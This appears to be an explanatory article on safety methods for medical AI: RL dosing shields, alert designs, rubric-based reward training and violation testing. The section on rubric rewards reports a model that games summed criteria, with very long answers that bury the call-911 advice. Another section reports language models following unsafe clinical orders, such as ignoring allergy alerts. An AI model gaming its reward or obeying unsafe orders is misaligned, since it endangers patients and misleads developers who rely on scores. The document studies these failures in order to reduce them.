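Even an option that the shield penalises remains possible. The shield multiplies the option's probability by e⁻⁵ (about 1/148), e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵, depending on the setting, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the policy gave a dangerous dose a probability of 99%, that dose would still have a 40% chance after the mildest penalty and 0.4% after the middle one. If every option received the same penalty, the probabilities would not change.

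### An afternoon with the shield

Maya is an invented 15-year-old with type 1 diabetes. At three o'clock her blood sugar is 150, and insulin from lunch is still working. Leaving meals aside, the policy has four options:

| Insulin | Policy's probability | Lowest blood sugar in forecast | Penalty? | Probability after mildest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 92 | No | 94.3% |
| 1 unit | 20% | 76 | Yes | 1.3% |
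| 2 units | 55% | 61 | Yes | 3.5% |
| 3 units | 15% | 47 | Yes | 1.0% |

Without the shield, the software would most likely recommend two units of insulin, which would lower Maya's glucose to 61. The shield makes no insulin the most likely recommendation. But if the software draws its recommendation at random according to these probabilities, it will still recommend insulin nearly 6% of the time. The middle penalty reduces this to about 0.04%.

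The shield also penalises one unit, although the forecast of 76 is above the clinical limit of 70. It adds ten points to the limit to allow for forecasting errors, so it discourages some safe doses.

Maya then goes for a run that the forecast did not account for, and by four o'clock her glucose is 74. The shield makes no forecast and the smallest dose carries no penalty, so only the policy itself can prevent a recommendation of one more unit. At 66, the simulator's own rule blocks insulin. At 57, the shield activates again and pushes the policy towards 15 grams of carbohydrate.

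### Where the shield helped and where it did not

The abstract reports gains in time in range of 13% to 14% for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lag and CPO. Those figures come from type 2 diabetes with a pump, and the gains elsewhere were smaller:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Gain with shield, type 1 (points) | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
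|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

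With the shield, CPO and PPO-Lag averaged about 87% across the three types of diabetes, roughly the same as on their training patients. FOCOPS and CUP reached about 80%, well below their results on training patients. PCPO hardly improved, because the shield can only adjust the probabilities a policy gives it. The largest gain without a pump, 11.8 points for CRPO, has a reported spread of exactly zero, which suggests it comes from one training run instead of the usual three.

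In the detailed tables, low blood sugar became less frequent in all 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. High blood sugar became more frequent in 11 of them, although the text describes a consistent fall in both for type 1. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, blood sugar also became more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute the added variability to rescue carbohydrate, which raises blood sugar abruptly, and regard it as a necessary trade-off for preventing severe lows. That is plausible, but all three algorithms also produced more high readings, so the added variability was not harmless.

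The team also tested a shield made only of fixed rules, similar to those in commercial insulin pumps. It blocked insulin when blood sugar was below 100 and falling, and usually forced a dose when it was above 250. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, this shield cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the forecasting shield cut it to 5.5%. But the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 7.1%, because the forced doses lowered blood sugar too far, the lows triggered carbohydrate intake, and blood sugar rose again. With PPO-Lag, the fixed rules reduced time in range from 79% to 73%.

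A further test varied how much of the advice the virtual patients followed. When they accepted half of it, the forecasting shield still added 1.9 to 5.0 points, depending on the algorithm. When they accepted all of it, CPO gained 3.5 points on average, less than half of its 7.8-point average gain in the main results, although the conditions appear to be the same.

### When the forecast is wrong

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for options that pass the forecast. If the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with a probability of at most α, then

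Pr(lowest actual blood sugar ≥ 70) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee does not cover options that the policy picks even though they fail the check. It also depends on the accuracy of the forecast. The average error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main accuracy test, but in a separate comparison on an unseen test set it was above 10 in five of the nine groups, and 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. With an error that large, a child with a forecast minimum of 85 could be heading for 55. The shift between patients that the shield is meant to correct can therefore also affect the shield's own model.

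Kwon and colleagues warn that acute stress or an unrecorded meal could also invalidate the forecast. Fixed rules avoid forecasting errors but still need correct data, such as an up-to-date kidney test for the metformin rule. More generally, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a check can establish safety only if the system observes the true state within known error bounds.

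### What to do with a forbidden recommendation

When a shield finds a recommendation unsafe, the developer can remove that recommendation and let the model choose again, which engineers call action masking. This is easy when there are few options, as in the Singapore diabetes system. However, the next-best option may be a poor one, and there is little reason to trust it if the model's first choice was absurd.

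When a recommended dose is outside the permitted range, the software can substitute the nearest permitted value, which is called clipping when the limit is a simple ceiling. This preserves part of the model's recommendation and works well when the dose is only slightly too high, but it can also hide a serious error. Suppose a nurse enters a blood sugar of 100 mg/dL as 100 in a field meant for millimoles per litre, so that the software reads it as about 18 times too high. The model recommends 60 units of insulin, and the shield clips this to a maximum of 10, which looks like an ordinary dose even though the patient needs none.

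Krasowski and colleagues compared these designs on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. Moving to the nearest safe action tended to leave the system at the edge of the safe region, where it had fewer safe options at the next step. Replacing the unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one worked better on average. Doctors would not accept a random dose, but a fixed fallback, such as keeping the current dose, is also chosen without regard to how close it is to the unsafe one.

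A third design shows the recommendation and asks the clinician to confirm it. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which the user can usually dismiss by acknowledging it, from a hard stop, which prevents the order or requires a step such as calling a pharmacist. Soft stops allow exceptions, but staff dismiss most of these alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts.

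Some overrides are sensible. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood pressure treatment in kidney disease, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement first. But frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that staff also dismiss the alarms that matter. The forecasting shield for diabetes intervened in at least 28% of decisions for seven of the eight algorithms. With a decision every five minutes, that is at least 80 interventions a day, too many for anyone to confirm carefully.

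Hard stops are much more difficult to ignore, so a false block does more harm. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial of a nearly hard stop against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, which together can cause severe bleeding. After 57.2% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The hospital's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had received a necessary drug late. None of them was harmed. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, notes that the hospital abandoned the warning even though it worked much better than a milder one.

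Finally, the software can abstain from giving advice, which would have been the right response to the blood sugar in the wrong units. But this leaves the clinician without help in unusual cases, where help may be most valuable, and a junior doctor at night may take the lack of advice to mean that no treatment is needed. The screen should therefore state that the software has abstained and why.

A developer can use different designs for different rules. If nearly all doctors accept a ban, the software can remove the banned option. If doctors dispute a threshold, asking for confirmation is better, provided the request appears rarely. An extreme dose should prompt a check of the data before the software offers a substitute.

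### Planning around a block

A shield that works perfectly at each step can still lead to poor treatment over several steps. Suppose a shield allows a vasopressor dose to rise by at most 0.3 micrograms per kg per minute every four hours. A patient with sepsis is receiving none at noon. The survival estimates below are invented:

| Course of treatment | Dose at noon | Dose at 4 p.m. | Estimated survival |
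|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then give a high dose | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Start early and increase | 0.2 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Wait, then meet the shield | 0 | 0.3, reduced from 0.8 | 65% |

A policy trained without the shield chooses to wait, because an 80% chance of survival is better than 78%. At four o'clock it recommends 0.8, and the shield reduces this to 0.3. The patient's chance of survival is then 13 points lower than if treatment had started at noon. The shield cannot prevent this, because waiting at noon broke no rule.

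Training can prevent the mistake if it values each option by the best *permitted* action that could follow:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions a′ that the shield allows in s′]

With no discounting, waiting is now worth 65 and starting early is worth 78, so the policy starts early. The state used in training has to include the current dose, because the increases the shield will allow depend on it.

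Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. A policy trained without a safety filter scored 222 when it flew without one and 200 when it flew with one. A policy trained with the filter scored 214 when it flew with it. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375.

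The policy trained with the filter also came to depend on it. When the researchers removed the filter, the policy's score fell from 214 to 31. Penalizing each correction more heavily during training kept the average score at about 211 with or without the filter, but every policy broke some limits without it. A hospital that trains a model with a filter should therefore always keep the filter on when it runs the model.

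### Choosing between training and blocking

A perfect safety filter stops every action that could lead to a failure and changes nothing else. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and used behind such a filter can do as well in the long run as the best safe policy. Nobody can build a perfect filter for blood sugar or blood pressure, because nobody can predict a patient's response that well. A filter that learns its predictions is only an approximation, so *FAITH* (2026), a robotics paper on such filters, claims no guarantee for the controller it deploys.

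Training with the filter can have practical benefits even if the filter is imperfect. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), also from robotics, uses the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. However, these robots learn by trial and error, and Krasowski and colleagues say that experiments are still needed to give specific advice for learning from past records. Kwon and colleagues added their shield only after training, and name closer integration of the shield with training as future work.

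A block should be the final check for any explicit rule about the recommendation itself, such as a dose ceiling or a contraindication. It enforces the rule on any model, including one that a supplier updates without notice, and doctors can read and correct the rule. Where possible, the model should first be trained on the same rule so that its policy plans within it. Limits on outcomes such as low blood sugar need both training and a shield, and some risk remains because the shield relies on a forecast.

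A hospital that buys a finished language model usually cannot retrain it, so it has to block unsafe advice at the point of use. In their review of language models in eye care, Wang and colleagues recommend checking each recommendation against predefined clinical rules and keeping calculations separate from the model's text. They cite a test in which ChatGPT used a standard formula to calculate the strength of an artificial lens. About a fifth of its answers were wrong by more than half a dioptre, an error that ordinary code would not make. Before software can check written advice against the rules, it must correctly extract the drug and the dose.

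A hospital should record every block and have clinicians review a sample, whichever model it uses. If the shield changes a third of all recommendations, either the rule is too strict or the model does not suit the hospital's patients, and strengthening the shield will not fix either problem.

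## Training language models on doctors' criteria

A dosing system outputs a pair of numbers, which a shield can compare with a limit, but a language model answers in prose. Its answer about a patient with chest pain may recommend six things, make two of them depend on a test result, and leave out the one the patient needs most. A list of banned drugs and doses can catch a harmful recommendation but not a missing one. Order and emphasis matter too, because a reader may miss an instruction to call an ambulance if it comes late in a long answer.

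A rule against omissions requires a certain action in a certain situation, and ordinary code can check it if the situation and the action are both fields in a record. Written advice is harder to check this way because the required actions change with every question and a model can word the same recommendation in many different ways. Developers therefore use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one question, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance now". A doctor or another language model marks which criteria the answer meets. The marks can be used to measure how safe a model's advice is and as the reward in training.

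### Measuring harm in written advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to estimate how often following a model's advice exactly could seriously harm a patient. The latest version includes tests from mid-2026. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies based on the patient's record. The team changed details to protect patients' identities, and specialists approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. For each case, they also chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The original cases and their variations make 1,100 tasks but cover only 100 distinct clinical problems.

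To build the rubrics, the team asked eight language models for good and bad ways to handle each case and merged the suggestions into 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9, which gave 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The model should recommend it | Leaving it out (omission) | Severe, moderate, mild |
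| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | – |
| 3, 2, 1 | The model should not recommend it | Recommending it (commission) | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction, which the team presents as the weaker answer.

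Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst model's rate was about two-thirds of that.

These percentages do not predict how many patients would be hurt. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway. The cases are also questions that primary care doctors found hard enough to send to a specialist, so the results are weak evidence about routine visits or emergencies.

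A model can also have a weakness on one subject that its overall rate doesn't show. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions from 0 to 4. On nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous when it is likely to continue, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8 and a version of Claude Opus averaged 0.7. On ten scenarios in another group, their averages were much closer, at 0.7 and 0.5.

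### Which models the researchers tested

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering. Most of the testing took place in May and June 2026. According to the opinion piece *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026), the best of the widely used models, GPT-5.5, made potentially severe errors in 8.9% of cases, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, made them in 24.5%.

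The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. Their makers advertise the results more boldly. AMBOSS, which sells medical reference software, says it ranked first. Phull (2026) reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that his company's tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite, general-purpose models outperformed specialised tools on other medical benchmarks, so the clinical tools' advantage may depend on the test.

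Newer models have since replaced most of these. They are much stronger in general, but results from mid-2026 cannot show whether their advice leaves out less. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* scores models only on whether they correctly decide if a patient needs prompt attention. It uses 900 synthetic patients, 640 seriously ill and 260 not, so a model cannot do well by sending everyone to hospital. Because the test covers only this decision, its scores cannot be converted into NOHARM's error rates.

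### Doctors with and without the model

The same paper reports a randomised study of 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the 606 plans with the same rubrics and automatic grader.

Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI. But they still scored lower with AI than many of the models alone, partly because they made little use of it. Those who wrote to the model sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans, much as the clinical officers in Nairobi often followed AI Consult only in part. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or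 the model's own.

This finding may exaggerate what the physicians lost. The rubrics reward completeness, and a busy doctor may not write down an obvious step. Language models also proposed the actions in the rubrics, so a model's answer may match the listed items more easily than a doctor's. The comparison between physicians who used AI and those who chose not to is even weaker, because more diligent physicians may have been more likely to use it.

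### Turning a rubric into a reward

A developer who can score an answer can also train a model to raise the score. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same question, eight for example. A second language model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and a weighted sum turns these decisions into a reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

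Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for something the answer should avoid. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known medical benchmark of this kind. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, which can name the exact test or drug that a patient needs. It also has 34 consensus criteria, which practising clinicians wrote for use across many conversations. One concerns whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Reusable criteria like these can cover qualities that every answer should have.

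### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) shows how a model can improve on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation and get much worse on the clinicians' consensus criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with a summed rubric. They then measured coverage, the score on the conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness, the score on the consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training.

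Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A larger model in the same family showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that conversation, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

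The criteria used in training did not come straight from doctors. They came from RubricHub, a dataset built by an automated process, and typically numbered 20 to 30 per question. Better criteria might therefore have done less damage. But the way the reward combined them also mattered, as the researchers showed by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

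| Edit to the answer | Summed criteria | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so the loss of the most important advice barely showed in the summed reward. Naming one extra item more than offset that loss. Penalties have the same problem when a large enough gain can outweigh them, but here the gain consists of many small, easy points.

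### A missed ambulance on a small checklist

Suppose a man of 58 writes that he has had crushing pain in his chest for half an hour. An invented rubric for the answer has nine criteria in two groups:

| Group | Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent action | Tells him to call an ambulance now | 4 | Yes | No |
| | Tells him not to drive | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| | Tells him to rest | 2 | Yes | Yes |
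| | Tells him to have someone with him | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| | Tells him to have a list of his medicines ready | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Background | Mentions a heart attack | 2 | No | Yes |
| | Mentions other possible causes | 2 | No | Yes |
| | Mentions tests a doctor might do | 2 | No | Yes |
| | Mentions risk factors such as smoking | 2 | No | Yes |

Answer A is short and tells the patient to call for help. Answer B is long and friendly, and suggests that he rest and ask a relative to drive him to his doctor later in the week. If the points are simply added up, A earns 12 of 20 (60%) and B earns 16 (80%), so training pushes the model towards B. The 8 points B earns for background more than offset the 4 it misses.

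If a group instead earns its points only when the answer meets every criterion in it, Answer A still earns 60%, for the first group. Answer B leaves out the ambulance, so it loses all 12 points for urgent action, including those for resting and not driving. It keeps only the 8 for background, or 40%. Training then favours A.

Grouping still allows trade-offs between groups. If the developer adds three more background criteria worth 2 points each and B meets them all, B earns 14 of 26 points (54%) and A earns 12 (46%). B then outscores A again, despite missing the ambulance criterion.

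### What grouping recovered

ProRubric, the method the study proposes, has a language model sort each checklist before training starts into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. In triage, the groups might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. The language model then rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a condition such as delaying urgent care. An answer that meets this condition fails the whole group, whatever else it contains.

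These are the medical results for the small model, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Summed, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
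| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric had the highest coverage in the table and recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost through summing, but the model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the original. The researchers explain that the original model scored well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that missed most of the specific requirements, and they regard ProRubric as a better compromise between appropriateness and coverage. In an emergency, a short, clear answer may be better for the patient even if it covers less.

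Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help. A higher weight raises the reward for the important decision, but the model can still collect the easy points as before. Shorter answers hardly helped either, so length alone does not explain the damage.

The table also shows that strict grouping is not essential. A judge that read the whole unchanged checklist and gave one mark from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric. Giving partial credit for a group made no clear difference either. In all these methods, no criterion earns points entirely on its own. Developers of a medical model could therefore try the overall mark first, since it needs no new groups or descriptions. However, doctors would find it harder to see which failure had lowered a mark.

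The researchers got a larger improvement by adding one criterion for whether the answer was direct, kept to the question and suited the user. Appropriateness rose to about 34 with summed criteria and 43 with ProRubric. The original training therefore failed partly because its rubric left out these qualities, which clinicians care about.

Appropriateness was highest when the researchers trained the small model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. It rose to 66.3, above the original model's score, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. But the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged. Using a rubric to choose good examples seems much less risky than training a model to maximise its rubric score, because the model is not rewarded for finding new ways to collect points.

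The models in all of these runs were small by current standards and answered a single message. A larger model might make the key decision correctly more often and depend less on easy points, but it might also be better at finding them.

### A veto on safety failures

A developer can also prevent trade-offs between groups by adding a veto, which sets an answer's reward to zero or some fixed low value if it fails a critical safety criterion, whatever else it contains. In the chest-pain example, answer B would then score zero, however much background information it included. ProRubric's failure clauses are vetoes too, but each applies only within its own group.

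A veto slows learning when the model usually fails it. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of mentioning the ambulance in each answer. In 43% of sets of eight answers, none mentions it, so all eight score zero and the model has no better answer to learn from. A milder form of this problem occurred in the ProRubric study when researchers merged all the criteria into one group. About two-thirds of the sets of answers then received identical rewards, and coverage was slightly lower. A developer can reduce the problem by first training the model on good examples, so that at least some answers pass.

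A veto on one kind of error can encourage the opposite error. If the model loses all its marks for missing an emergency and none for a false alarm, its safest policy is to send everyone to hospital. NOHARM's physicians also treated unnecessary referral as an error, and included referral to an emergency room in their example of inappropriate care for a simple urinary infection. The rubric for a harmless complaint should therefore penalise unnecessary referral, and the training questions should include many harmless complaints.

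Vetoes, like outright bans on a treatment, are best kept for failures that nearly all doctors agree on, such as the errors that all three physicians in NOHARM rated as severe. Missed emergencies are an obvious candidate. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test that found that ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

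### A safety reminder in the prompt

A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still change the model's instructions. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short reminder makes models less likely to follow an unsafe order. *Communications Medicine* published the paper online on September 26, 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (2026).

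The Mount Sinai team gave 20 models 601 cases, each with two unsafe and two safe options. Of these, 501 were synthetic, with instructions such as to ignore an allergy alert. The other 100 used real discharge recommendations from the MIMIC-IV database. In one, the patient's record calls for blood tests and a follow-up visit within a week, but the model is told not to arrange them, to reduce workload. Some prompts added pressure, such as an order from a superior or a promise that someone else would take responsibility. Some also included a short reminder to check or ask for help, rather than go ahead, if an option would break policy or endanger the patient.

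| Cases | Unsafe choices without reminder | Unsafe choices with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| From real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Nordqvist reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. It removed nearly half of the unsafe choices in the cases from real records, but models still made an unsafe choice in about a quarter of those cases. The overall rates depend on the mix of cases, and would have been about 29% and 16% with equal numbers of the two kinds.

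Pressure affected the models' choices less than the reminder did. Without a reminder, models chose unsafely in 14.3% of cases with no added pressure and in 16.0% when a superior gave the order, so most of the unsafe choices would have happened without any pressure. However, the reported overall rate of 16.6% is inconsistent with the rates for the seven conditions, which are all between 14.3% and 16.0%, because an average cannot be higher than all of its parts. The team may have calculated the two sets of figures differently, or one of them may be wrong.

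The test also suits the reminder unusually well because the safe options included verifying the facts and asking for guidance, which is almost exactly what the reminder recommends. If the model had to write its own answer, it would have to notice the danger and work out what to verify. All the cases also seem to involve an unsafe request, so a model that escalated everything would score perfectly, even though it would soon exhaust the staff in a hospital.

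Repeating a question could also change the answer. Nordqvist reports that in 80.4% of the sets of ten identical runs, the model chose the same option every time. Some of the other sets mixed safe and harmful choices, so a single safe answer does not show that the model will answer safely next time.

A reminder takes little effort to add, so a hospital has little reason not to try one, provided it also counts needless escalations. But a reminder gives no firm protection. A block at the point of use is much more reliable for orders that a computer can recognise, such as a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

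### When a model judges instead of a doctor

Training needs far more judgments than doctors can supply. The ProRubric runs involved scoring 512 answers at each of 300 steps, or about 150,000 answers, each against a whole checklist. A language model has to do the scoring, so doctors' criteria affect the trained model only as the scoring model interprets them.

Automatic graders agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another, though that agreement is not always strong. In NOHARM, the grader's agreement with three physicians was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. ProRubric checked its main grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against 60,896 physician labels from HealthBench. The grader scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65, on a measure where random guessing scores at most about 0.5. For complex responses, the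 figures were 0.45 and 0.57. Deciding whether an answer mentions a particular blood test is apparently much easier than deciding whether it handles a complicated question well.

The same answers can also get very different scores from different judges. The model trained on summed criteria scored 26.0 for appropriateness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and about 70 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge used in training. ProRubric scored higher than the sum with both judges, by 10.8 points with one and 6.1 with the other. In blind comparisons without a rubric, the judges disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved the model. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the original model's medical answers in 33% and GPT-5.6-luna picked them in 80%. No doctors compared these answers, so it is unclear which judge was right.

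Training makes this problem worse because it rewards any answer that the judge overrates. Before training, on about a quarter of the clinicians' criteria, the judge from the training family passed the answer and the other judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not. After training on summed criteria, this happened on nearly half of them. A judge that agrees well with doctors on ordinary answers therefore may not agree well with them on answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to score highly with that judge.

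Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models to assess medical answers for harm, because physician ratings like those in NOHARM are hard to produce at scale. NOHARM offers some support for mixing models from different companies. When one model revised another's advice, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model revised its own. But the models in a jury can still all make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on much of the same text.

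Doctors' time is probably best used on the answers that training has changed most. At regular intervals, a developer could give doctors pairs of answers to the same question, one from before training and one from after, without saying which is which. In the ProRubric study, most of the decline in appropriateness came early. On a sample of 300 questions, training on summed criteria lowered it from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so even one such check near the start could have revealed the drop.

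## Testing a model against its safety requirements

A model trained on doctors' rules, limits or checklists can still break the requirements behind them, so developers have to test the finished product. Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical reinforcement learning system on an "evidence ladder" of six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it but does not replace them:

| Rung | Question | What a team with a sepsis dosing system might show |
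|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem true to clinical practice? | Doctors' reasons for the chosen states, doses and reward |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | How often doctors gave the recommended doses, and which of their reasons the records lack |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, with their uncertainty |
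| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Results for subgroups, other hospitals and other reward weights |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Silent running, then trials |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, and a plan for switching the system off |

No rung is devoted to counting broken rules, although this is the most direct test of a safety requirement and usually the cheapest.

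### Counting broken rules

The tester runs the model on records kept out of training and counts how often its recommendations break each rule. The violation rate depends heavily on which cases the tester counts. In the AI Clinician project, the rule against withholding fluid from patients with very low arterial and venous pressures applied to only 661 of 984,269 data points. A system that broke this rule every time it applied would have a violation rate of 0.07% across all the data but 100% across those 661 points. The overall rate shows how often staff would meet the problem, while the rate among applicable cases shows whether the model follows the rule.

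Counting violations separately for each group of patients can reveal a problem that the overall rate hides. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30 of 3,000 relevant cases, or 1%. If 27 of those violations are among the 300 patients on dialysis, the rate is 9% for them and 0.1% for everyone else.

Testers should repeat the count at several thresholds, in case the model has learned to stay just below one of them. A second count at 0.7, for example, would have included the vasopressor jumps of 0.746 that Jia's team left out.

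Even a count of zero leaves some doubt. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, this chance is 4.9%. A model that breaks the rule once in 100 cases could therefore pass the test with a little bad luck for the tester, and a hospital with 5,000 such cases a year would see about 50 violations. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level:

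| Relevant cases, all without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Patients needed if the rule applies to one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500,000 |

A single violation in 300 cases would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%. The cases also have to be independent. If they are hourly decisions for only 20 patients, and the model tends to treat each patient either well or badly throughout, the test effectively has 20 cases. Even if it finds no violations, the highest plausible share of patients with a violation is then 14%.

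Testers, like developers, can also alter patient records to check that a model's output doesn't change in the wrong direction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes such audits for sepsis, based on international guidelines. For example, a tester could lower a patient's mean arterial pressure from 70 to 50 mmHg and check that the recommended vasopressor dose does not fall. The paper argues that standard measures of how closely a policy imitates doctors cannot detect whether it follows clinical principles.

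Neither test shows whether following the model's advice would improve patients' outcomes, because a model can obey every rule and still recommend a poor dose from those permitted.

### Estimating outcomes from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation tries to answer that question without treating anyone. Its simplest form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would probably have done:

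Weight = new policy's probability of the treatment / doctors' probability of the treatment

Suppose 100 patients look the same in the records. Doctors gave 20 of them vasopressin, a second vasopressor that can be added to noradrenaline, and the new policy would give it to 80.

| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0.8/0.2 = 4 |
| No vasopressin | 80 | 48 (60%) | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |

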